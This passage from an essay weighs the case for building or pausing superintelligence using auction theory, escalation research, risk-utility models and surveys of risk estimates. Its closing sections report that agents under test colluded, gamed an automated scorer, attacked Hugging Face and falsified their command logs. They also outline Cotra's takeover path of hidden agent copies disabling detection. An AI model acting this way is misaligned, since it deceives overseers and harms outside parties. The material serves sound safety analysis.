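| $1.95 | $2.00 | −$1.95 | −$1.05 |

Once the bids pass 50 cents, the players together owe more than a dollar, and once the bids pass a dollar, even the winner loses money. But at every step, bidding again costs a player 10 cents more than stopping and brings a chance of winning the dollar, so it is worthwhile whenever the rival is more than 10% likely to drop out. The money already bid doesn't affect this reasoning, so a player who follows it can be ruined without committing the sunk-cost error.

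Shubik found that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. If each player dropped out one time in ten, the two would pay about a dollar in total on average, and only about 4% of auctions would raise as much as three dollars, so Shubik's players must have dropped out less often. He recommended playing the game at parties "when spirits are high", so his results may not tell us much about how boards of directors behave.

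O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out what perfectly rational players would do if each had $2.50 and bid in steps of five cents. The first should open with 60 cents and the other should not bid. The reasoning works backward from the $2.50 limit. A player who has bid $1.55 would pay 95 cents more to jump to $2.50 and win the dollar for certain, so nobody should challenge a bid of $1.55. Because $1.55 is safe from challenge, a player at 60 cents would pay 95 cents more to reach it. A rival who has bid nothing would therefore need to bid $1.55 to be safe, which is more than the dollar is worth.

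O'Neill concludes that the dollar auction is "not innately a trap" and that it exploits bidders' irrationality. But his players know each other's budgets and foresee every later move, which rival companies and governments can rarely do. Odegaard and Zheng (2017) describe equilibria in which a trailing player keeps trying to catch up and gives up only once their bid is a certain amount below the current price.

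A development race resembles the auction because the losers pay for their research too, and a competitor that is slightly behind can hope that one more round of spending will put it ahead. The main difference is that a runner-up may still earn revenue. If the second-highest bidder received 30 cents, winning would be worth only 70 cents more than losing, and another bid would make sense only if the rival were more than 14% likely to drop out. Revenue for the runner-up therefore weakens the reason to outbid a rival, but it may also attract more competitors, because they would lose less money if they lost the race.

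Companies can also sell products along the way, while a bidder's money buys only a place in the dollar auction. But a bidder knows what a dollar is worth and can see the rival's bid, while companies in a race may not know the value of the prize or how far ahead their rivals are. An unsafe superintelligence could also kill people who never entered the race, whereas bidders harm only themselves.

Players in Shubik's dollar auction can escape by agreeing to stop and share the dollar, but each needs a reason to believe the other won't bid again. Without such a reason, Conversable Economist advises leaving early. The player who leaves loses to the other, but both lose less than if they had continued.

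### Jobs, suppliers and political allies

The historian Thomas Hughes described how momentum develops in whole industries. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he studied the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1930. The system included manufacturers that depended on its orders, universities that trained its engineers, banks that financed it, and laws and public agencies that developed to suit it. Hughes thought that as a system matures, it shapes society more and society shapes it less. He called this technological momentum, though he didn't think it made a system unstoppable.

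His earlier study of the German chemical industry shows how momentum can carry a project from one purpose to another. Before and during the First World War, BASF built large plants that made ammonia under high pressure, which Germany needed for explosives as well as fertiliser. When the war ended, BASF still had engineers and equipment suited to high-pressure chemistry, and it used them to make methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that synthetic petrol couldn't compete. But IG Farben, which BASF had merged into, had invested heavily in synthetic petrol, and in 1933 the company obtained a price guarantee from the new Nazi government.

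Past investment can keep a project going even if nobody falls for the sunk-cost fallacy. An engineer who has spent 15 years learning high-pressure chemistry will earn more if the work continues, and a specialised plant may be worth little in any other use. People with so much at stake also have a strong reason to lobby. A project that pays 1,000 people $50,000 each and costs 50 million taxpayers $3 each loses the country $100 million. The 1,000 people will still fight to keep it, while hardly any taxpayer will write a letter to save $3. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

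This mechanism seems the most likely to keep a large project going for decades, because it can outlast the people who made the first decision, but it is harder to test than a bias studied in the laboratory. Hughes's evidence is a set of case histories, and a historian who looks for momentum will mostly study systems that survived.

### When the most optimistic builder decides

A bad project can also go ahead because many people are free to start it. Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, call this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They imagine several well-meaning people who each judge whether an action would be good for everyone, and any one of them can take it alone. If their judgments contain random errors, the person who most overestimates the action's value is the most likely to act. The largest overestimate is likely to grow with the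 number of people who could act.

For example, suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1. Several developers estimate its value independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer builds the project if its estimate is above zero.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
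| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

In this example, every developer has good intentions and makes a fair estimate, and no one has spent anything yet. If the five developers followed a majority vote, the chance of building would fall from 58% to about 3%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deference when people can arrange it. When they can't, each should require a higher estimate before acting, because being the only one willing to go ahead is a sign of having made a mistake.

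The effect is weaker when developers make similar errors. Competing companies often read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they all made the same error, the chance of building would stay at 16% no matter how many companies there were. The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block an action, because the most pessimistic person can prevent something good. So the argument supports pooling judgments but gives no general reason to prefer caution.

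The same kind of selection can continue inside a project. People who come to think the project is a mistake are more likely to leave, so those who remain will be more confident in it on average, even if none of them has changed their mind.

### When persisting is reasonable

People who persist with a failing project sometimes gain a better reputation. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, and concludes that people trust decision-makers who escalate their commitment and that those decision-makers are more trustworthy. Umphres (2020) found in other experiments that people rated those who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there was no earlier investment, they rated those who stopped more highly. A manager who fears that stopping would damage her career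 may therefore be right. But continuing may be rational for her and still irrational for her organisation, because it pays for the project while she receives the benefit.

Past spending can also provide information. Suppose a company thinks a new method has a 50% chance of ever working, and that if it does work, it will succeed within ten years, with each year equally likely. The chance of success in the first year is then 5%. After nine years of failure, the chance that the method will ever work has dropped to 9%. But all of that 9% falls in the tenth year, so spending in year ten is nearly twice as likely to bring success as spending in year one was. The company might sensibly pay for year ten even though it now thinks the method will probably fail, but it should stop if that year fails too.

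A nearly finished project can deserve more money simply because little remains to pay, but only if the estimate of what remains is accurate. Suppose a tunnel will be worth $2 billion when it opens, and the engineers always say that it needs $1 billion more. The owners seem right to continue each time, but if the engineers are wrong four times before they are right, the owners will have spent $5 billion on a tunnel worth $2 billion. After several wrong estimates, the owners should question the next one.

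Gwern argues that many supposed sunk-cost errors are not errors, because switching has its own disadvantages and people who abandon every project when a better one appears may never finish anything. He also finds little evidence that the bias harms individuals much. In two studies of mosquito nets in Africa, people who had paid for a net used it no more than people who got one free. In American basketball, one analysis found that coaches gave too much playing time to highly ranked players who performed badly, but a reanalysis found a weaker effect. People who do badly on sunk-cost questions report only slightly more bad outcomes, such as bounced cheques and missed flights.

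He accepts that large organisations often continue with failing projects, but attributes this mainly to competition and internal politics. In his view, the British and French governments kept funding the supersonic airliner Concorde because at each stage the politicians and officials involved had an interest in doing so. *Wronging past rights* suggests that sunk costs help explain why the US government continued its interrogation programme for years after early reports that it was ineffective. The same doubt applies here, because officials who had defended the programme also had reputations to protect.

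Gwern's argument weakens the claim that individual psychology explains why projects continue, but it partly supports Hughes's account. If the cause is political, teaching people about the sunk-cost fallacy will do little, and stopping a project may require compensating those who would lose from it.

### Telling persistence from escalation

One way to check for escalation is to ask whether a newcomer would continue the project. Gwern quotes a blog commenter who recommended regularly pretending "that you were magically teleported into your current situation". The newcomer should inherit everything useful the project has produced, including half-built facilities and the lessons of its failures. If the newcomer would still stop, the present owners need some other reason to continue.

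Imagining an outsider's position reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar-proof aircraft as another company's project, 64% of students still wanted to finish it, compared with 85% when they imagined running the company. Bringing in a real newcomer may work better. Kenneth Dunegan studied a functioning organisation and found support, under some conditions, for giving later decisions to someone who hadn't made the first one. However, a new chief executive inherits the old one's investors, staff and political allies, and may continue the project for their sake. A newcomer can detect the kind of momentum Hughes described only if they gain nothing from the project's survival.

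Another test is whether the decision-makers set stopping conditions in advance. A bidder in Shubik's auction who sets a firm limit of 50 cents can't lose more than 50 cents. For a development project, the condition might be an exhausted budget, a missed deadline or a failed safety test, and outsiders should be able to tell whether it has been met. Continuing after that point suggests escalation, unless the builders have learned something they couldn't have anticipated. Repeatedly raising the limit is stronger evidence of escalation.

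The experimental support for such rules is limited. Gwern cites several studies in which explicit budgets reduced escalation. One of his sources, a study by Itamar Simonson and Staw, compared several remedies, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a failed replication in which making people account for how they decided didn't have the original effect. When bank managers tried to stop their loan officers from escalating, some officers evaded the new rules, although the results still seem to have improved overall.

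A project's stated purpose can also change. Conlon and Garland suggest that people may begin a project to make money and end up wanting mainly to finish it. A new purpose can be a good one, as when a drug for one disease turns out to treat another. But if the purpose changes several times while the plan stays the same, the people in charge should be able to show that they would have started the project for its present purpose alone.

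## Whose lives count, how much risk is acceptable, and who consents

People who agree on every probability may still disagree about whether a project is worth starting today, because they may differ on whose lives count, how to value extra wealth or extra years, and whether anyone has the right to take such a risk.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

On the impersonal view, extinction is bad mainly because of the lives that would have followed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many there might be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

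Bostrom concludes that these numbers favour caution, despite seeming to favour haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the future lasts a billion years, each equally good. A one-year delay loses a billionth of the future's value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about a hundredth, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose. So a year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. In the basic model of Bostrom's 2026 paper, which counts only people alive today, a year's wait must cut a 20% risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile.

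Some readers wondered why Bostrom had switched from arguing from the interests of future people to arguing from those of existing people, but *Astronomical Waste* already contains both arguments. If nobody now alive could live to see the galaxies settled, he wrote, extinction would take about 40 years from each living person, a disaster comparable to poverty or disease. But he thought nobody could confidently put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our lifetimes below 1%. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore care about speed as well as safety, because those people benefit only if they survive until the breakthroughs arrive.

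The impersonal argument for patience works only if the far future counts nearly as much as the present. If people cared 1% less about each successive year, a year's delay would lose about 1% of the future's value, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of waiting.

It also requires humanity to last. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to a *Summary* of his paper, high risk in later centuries reduces the value of surviving this one. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add one more century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add five years. The future is astronomically valuable only if we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk falls close to zero.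 A safe superintelligence might end that period, in which case making it safe matters far more than building it early.

Waiting has its own danger on the impersonal view, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease might destroy humanity first. A simple model compares the two dangers. Suppose the only goal is that humanity reaches a safe superintelligence eventually. Write λ for the yearly rate of extinction from other causes and P(t) for the chance that a launch at time t is safe. The overall chance of success is

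e^(−λt) × P(t)

Waiting increases this as long as P grows, in proportion to its current size, faster than λ. If safety research makes the risk of a launch fall at a rate r, people should launch when that risk reaches

p* = λ / (λ + r)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk from AI is about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years. Bostrom's basic model gave 8 months for the same starting risk and rate of progress. The two formulas are almost identical, but Bostrom's uses the rate at which individuals die, while this one uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out.

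A government that cares mainly about its own survival falls between the two. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a war will destroy it, it should launch once the risk from launching falls to about 8.7%. Better safety methods could therefore bring a dangerous launch forward. If a new technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, this government would launch at once instead of about three years later, and others would lose that time to try to persuade it to wait.

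Some impersonal arguments even favour speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell consider dangers that depend on how advanced technology is. If each year at a given level of technology carries the same risk, moving slowly adds years at that level and so adds to the total risk. This is a good argument about nuclear weapons, which are dangerous for as long as people have them. It applies less well to superintelligence, because much of the danger comes from building it at all, and people can use the time beforehand to reduce that danger.

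### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Economists have a standard way of comparing money with the risk of death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies it to AI, in a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in revised form in 2024. He measures a person's well-being in a year as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

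Here c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and γ is the curvature, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death counts as zero. The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. This matches the usual American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

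In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. People should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because beyond that point a 1% risk of death outweighs 10% growth. How long this takes depends on the curvature:

| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
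|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are, so large gambles for wealth can be worthwhile. When γ is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 today and would rise to 6.5 if consumption doubled and to 6.75 if it doubled again, but it could never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, so nobody should risk more than a 1 in 7 chance of death to get it.

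In Jones's second model, there is a single risk of extinction at the start, and people compare AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same benefit, so with his discounting the highest acceptable risk of extinction halves from 1 in 7 (about 14%) to 7.1%, even if AI delivers infinite consumption at once. Log utility has no upper limit, so under that assumption infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and points out that much of the economics literature assumes utility with stronger curvature.

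The results change again if AI also lengthens lives. The next table shows the highest risk worth taking in the second model if the yearly death rate stays at 1% and if AI halves it to 0.5%.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
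| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because a person can enjoy each year as much as the last. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and with Jones's discounting this alone would justify a 25% risk. At the two higher curvatures, wealth adds only a few percentage points to that. So someone who accepts those curvatures can justify a large gamble on superintelligence by its medical benefits but not by its effect on GDP.

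Caring more about the future can move the limit on acceptable risk in either direction. When Jones discounts the future much less, the limit for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does, since every later generation would live longer too. The rise seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares using the AI now only with never using it. If people can wait and get the longer lives later at a lower risk, a large future is a reason to wait. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause and, after a correction in August 2025, finds that some pause is best in certain cases.

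Jones's models also imply that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year instead of 1%, the average American should refuse to run the AI at all. But with a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much should want to run it for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%. The people who run AI companies are rich, so by this reasoning they should be unusually cautious about risking extinction for more wealth.

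Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that companies will build advanced AI and calculates how much people should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a death risk of roughly 0.3%.

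In his main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, typically because the risk was very low or because money did little to reduce it. These figures ignore future people. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the best spending level in the main example from 15.8% to 29.5%.

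The two papers answer different questions, and quoting only the first can mislead. Someone who would accept a 25% risk for a doubled lifespan still has good reason to spend heavily on lowering that risk first. Jones also notes that AI labs impose large risks on outsiders, so they will probably spend too little on safety if governments leave them alone. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

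### Whether expected value is the right test

All these calculations rely on expected value, which many philosophers distrust when the values are enormous. Bostrom's more cautious estimate is that the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. A one-in-a-trillion chance of securing that many lives has an expected value of 100 billion lives, so anyone who followed this calculation would sacrifice all 8 billion people now alive for that chance. Philosophers call this fanaticism. They often illustrate it with "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him a fantastic reward tomorrow. The man doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he assigns to the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

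The problem affects both sides of the dispute about superintelligence. The same method can imply that we should wait a million years for a tenth of a percentage point of safety, or that we should accept a 99% risk of extinction for the sake of infinite consumption.

One remedy is to put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, as Jones does with stronger curvature. But people close to the ceiling would then refuse a tiny extra risk even if accepting it could make the future a billion times larger. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that any theory must be reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, be timid in this way, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

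Others reply that the probabilities here aren't tiny. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses groups of comparable cases to make a starting estimate of how much of humanity's present resources advanced AI would come to control. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, although most of the comparisons don't make doom more likely than not, and Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and partly subjective. Someone can refuse to hand over a wallet on a one-in-a-trillion chance and still wear a seat belt, and a 5% risk is much larger than the risk on any car journey.

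The case for caution can also be made without the enormous payoffs. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments already apply to road safety, justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

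The harder objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Humanity has never built a superintelligence, so there is no record from which to estimate them. Jones describes the 1% and 2% yearly risks in his first model as "completely made up", yet the result depends on which one is used. With log utility, people should run the AI for 40 years at a risk of 1% but shut it down immediately at 2%, and no forecasting method can distinguish between those two risks.

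People who give up on probabilities still have to choose, though. A company that trains a more powerful model acts as if the risk were low enough, whether or not anyone there has written down a number. Some people prefer to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but that rule doesn't settle the choice because extinction is possible whether people build superintelligence or wait.

A more practical approach is to work out the highest acceptable risk and ask whether the real risk could plausibly exceed it. At a curvature of 2 or 3, wealth alone doesn't justify a risk above about 7%, and Hubinger estimates more than 10%. Someone who agrees with him and still wants to build has to rely on longer lives, the danger of letting a rival build first, or a different view of what wealth is worth. This comparison shows how precise a risk estimate has to be to change the decision, though it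 doesn't settle what the risk is.

### Whether a few may take the risk for everyone

Even a gamble with good odds can wrong people who never agreed to it. A surgeon who operated on a patient against her will couldn't justify it by citing the success rate. Bostrom's heart patient can weigh the odds and refuse the operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence exposes 8 billion people to a risk they can't refuse.

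People do impose some risks on others without asking. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and any airliner could crash into a house. If every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive or fly. We usually accept these activities because the danger from any one journey is very small, most people benefit from them, and governments regulate them and force careless drivers to pay for the harm they do. Superintelligence might benefit most people too, but a 10% or 15% chance of extinction is not small, and nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

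Supporters of building superintelligence reply that delay also kills people who never consented to it. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, a ten-year pause might cause hundreds of millions of deaths. On this view, requiring consent can't settle the matter, because neither building nor pausing would have everyone's consent.

The reply is stronger against some forms of restraint than others. A company that declines to build superintelligence leaves people to die of diseases it didn't cause, and most of us judge that less harshly than killing them. A government that bans a working cure comes closer to killing, because it stops patients from getting help that someone else is offering. A ban on superintelligence falls between the two, since the cure doesn't exist yet and the attempt to create it could kill people who don't want it. Patients can usually demand the right to try a dangerous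 drug, but that is because only they could die of it.

If unanimous consent is impossible, the alternative is a collective decision through a procedure that people can accept even when they lose. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for something like this when it makes public support a condition of building superintelligence. Children and future people can't vote, though, and a healthy majority could outvote the sick. It also isn't obvious that a majority in one country may accept a risk on behalf of people in all the others. But voters can end an unpopular pause at the next election, which gives some reason to treat waiting as the default until people have decided.

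### What the public would accept

Polls suggest that most Americans don't accept the present course. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proved safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on the issue, but others have found much the same. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. The pollsters told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place"; 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were unsure.

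That question mentions experts who support a pause but no disadvantage of pausing, which may have increased support for one. A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 included a reason to hurry, which was to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten still preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly. The argument from rivalry persuades many developers and officials but seems to persuade far fewer voters.

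People's answers also depend on the options a poll gives them. In September 2026 the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for the pace of development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

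The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) points the same way. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, most preferred measures to make AI safe to either an outright ban or letting companies develop it freely. So a yes-or-no question can produce a large majority for a ban even though many of those people would probably accept something milder. Very few people want faster development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and a quarter of all adults thought the pace was about right.

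Opposition to the companies comes partly from distrust. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% would make the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Many people also expect to gain little. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. People who expected AI to lead to a cure for ageing might answer all of these questions differently.

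None of these results shows how high a risk of extinction people would accept in return for much longer lives, the trade-off that Bostrom and Jones analyze. Häggström's belief that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk therefore remains a guess. The polls also cover only Americans, about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. If Jones is right about how wealth affects the choice, people in poorer countries might accept a higher risk, at least if they expected to share in the gains.

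## How likely disaster is and what delay would gain or lose

In Jones's models, a risk of a few per cent is worth taking for greater wealth, and perhaps 25% or 30% for much longer lives. Informed people's estimates of the actual risk range from below 1% to above 90%, so two people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions just by trusting different experts.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

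*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts sent to everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied in autumn 2023, a response rate of 15%. The survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in three ways, each put to different respondents.

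| Possible cause | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second question should have drawn lower answers than the first. It drew higher ones, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording. The averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Because 85% of those contacted didn't reply, worried researchers may be over- or under-represented. The survey is good evidence that the worry was common in the field in 2023, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% one.

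A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, and had them debate catastrophic risks for months. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The debate hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take the lower figure seriously, but their skill didn't carry over well to AI. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given about a 2% chance and the experts about 9%.

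### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

Some people close to the work now give much higher figures. Irving, who until recently was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, says the figure isn't precise and reflects several basic debates about AI's future and safety that remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. His estimate makes sense only if he finds the arguments for disaster about as good as those against it. Uncertainty alone doesn't lead to 50%, since a person can be unsure whether a lottery ticket will win without giving it even odds.

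According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Forbes Australia reported that he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of helpfulness, and that they are learning to game the grading. A takeover would not necessarily cause extinction, so his warning isn't directly comparable to Irving's figure.

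Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would advise governments to assume a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, but that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Hinton has explained that the lower figure takes into account the many colleagues who are less worried.

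The psychologist Steven Pinker, among the best-known sceptics, argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which people evolved to have but engineers have no need to put into a machine. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) again separates AI safety from AI doom.

Few of these people show how they reached their estimates. Carlsmith did in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which multiplies six probabilities: that people can build powerful AI agents by 2070 (65%), that they will have strong incentives to do so (80%), that aligned agents will be much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones (40%), that some misaligned agents will seek power in damaging ways (65%), that this power-seeking will grow until humanity loses power altogether (40%), and that this loss will be a catastrophe (95%). The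 product is about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The method makes disagreements easy to locate, but the result depends heavily on the probability given to each step. Giving each of the six steps 60% results in 5%, and giving each 90% results in 53%. Yudkowsky objects that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and never giving any of them a probability near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on such figures, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Evidence from the behaviour of actual AI systems is more reliable, and a good deal of it emerged in the summer of 2026.

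### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

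OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

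Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but once it was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in. The agents also found a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts they studied.

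Wijk and colleagues agreed the scope of their investigation with OpenAI, which could redact anything that wasn't public. They didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, for most of the reading. Its analysis was often unreliable, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

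### What the attack is evidence of

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a much smaller incident, in which a few agents separately escaped and stole the answers to their tasks. Compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, she writes, the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She then imagines how agents could go the rest of the way. First, they would keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to find it. They would then bring newer and more capable models into the group, while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI. By the time governments and armies depended on the models, the group could seize power. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months. The agents in July tried to fool an automated scorer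 and made little effort to hide from people, so she fears that the next such group could be harder to catch.

Amodei also considers what could happen if AI became more capable but behaved the same way. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the attack was mainly a failure of security, that known methods of control would have prevented it, and that more work on control would now help more than more work on alignment. They also think the attack supports their view that danger grows gradually, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. But they admit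 they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This is a significant concession because familiar safety methods work only if companies use them.

Danger that builds gradually also helps only if people hear the warnings in time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point out that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. The company didn't disclose the attack until late July, and outside investigators didn't show how serious it had been until late August. Control may also become harder. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment, and researchers don't expect better security alone to be enough as agents improve.

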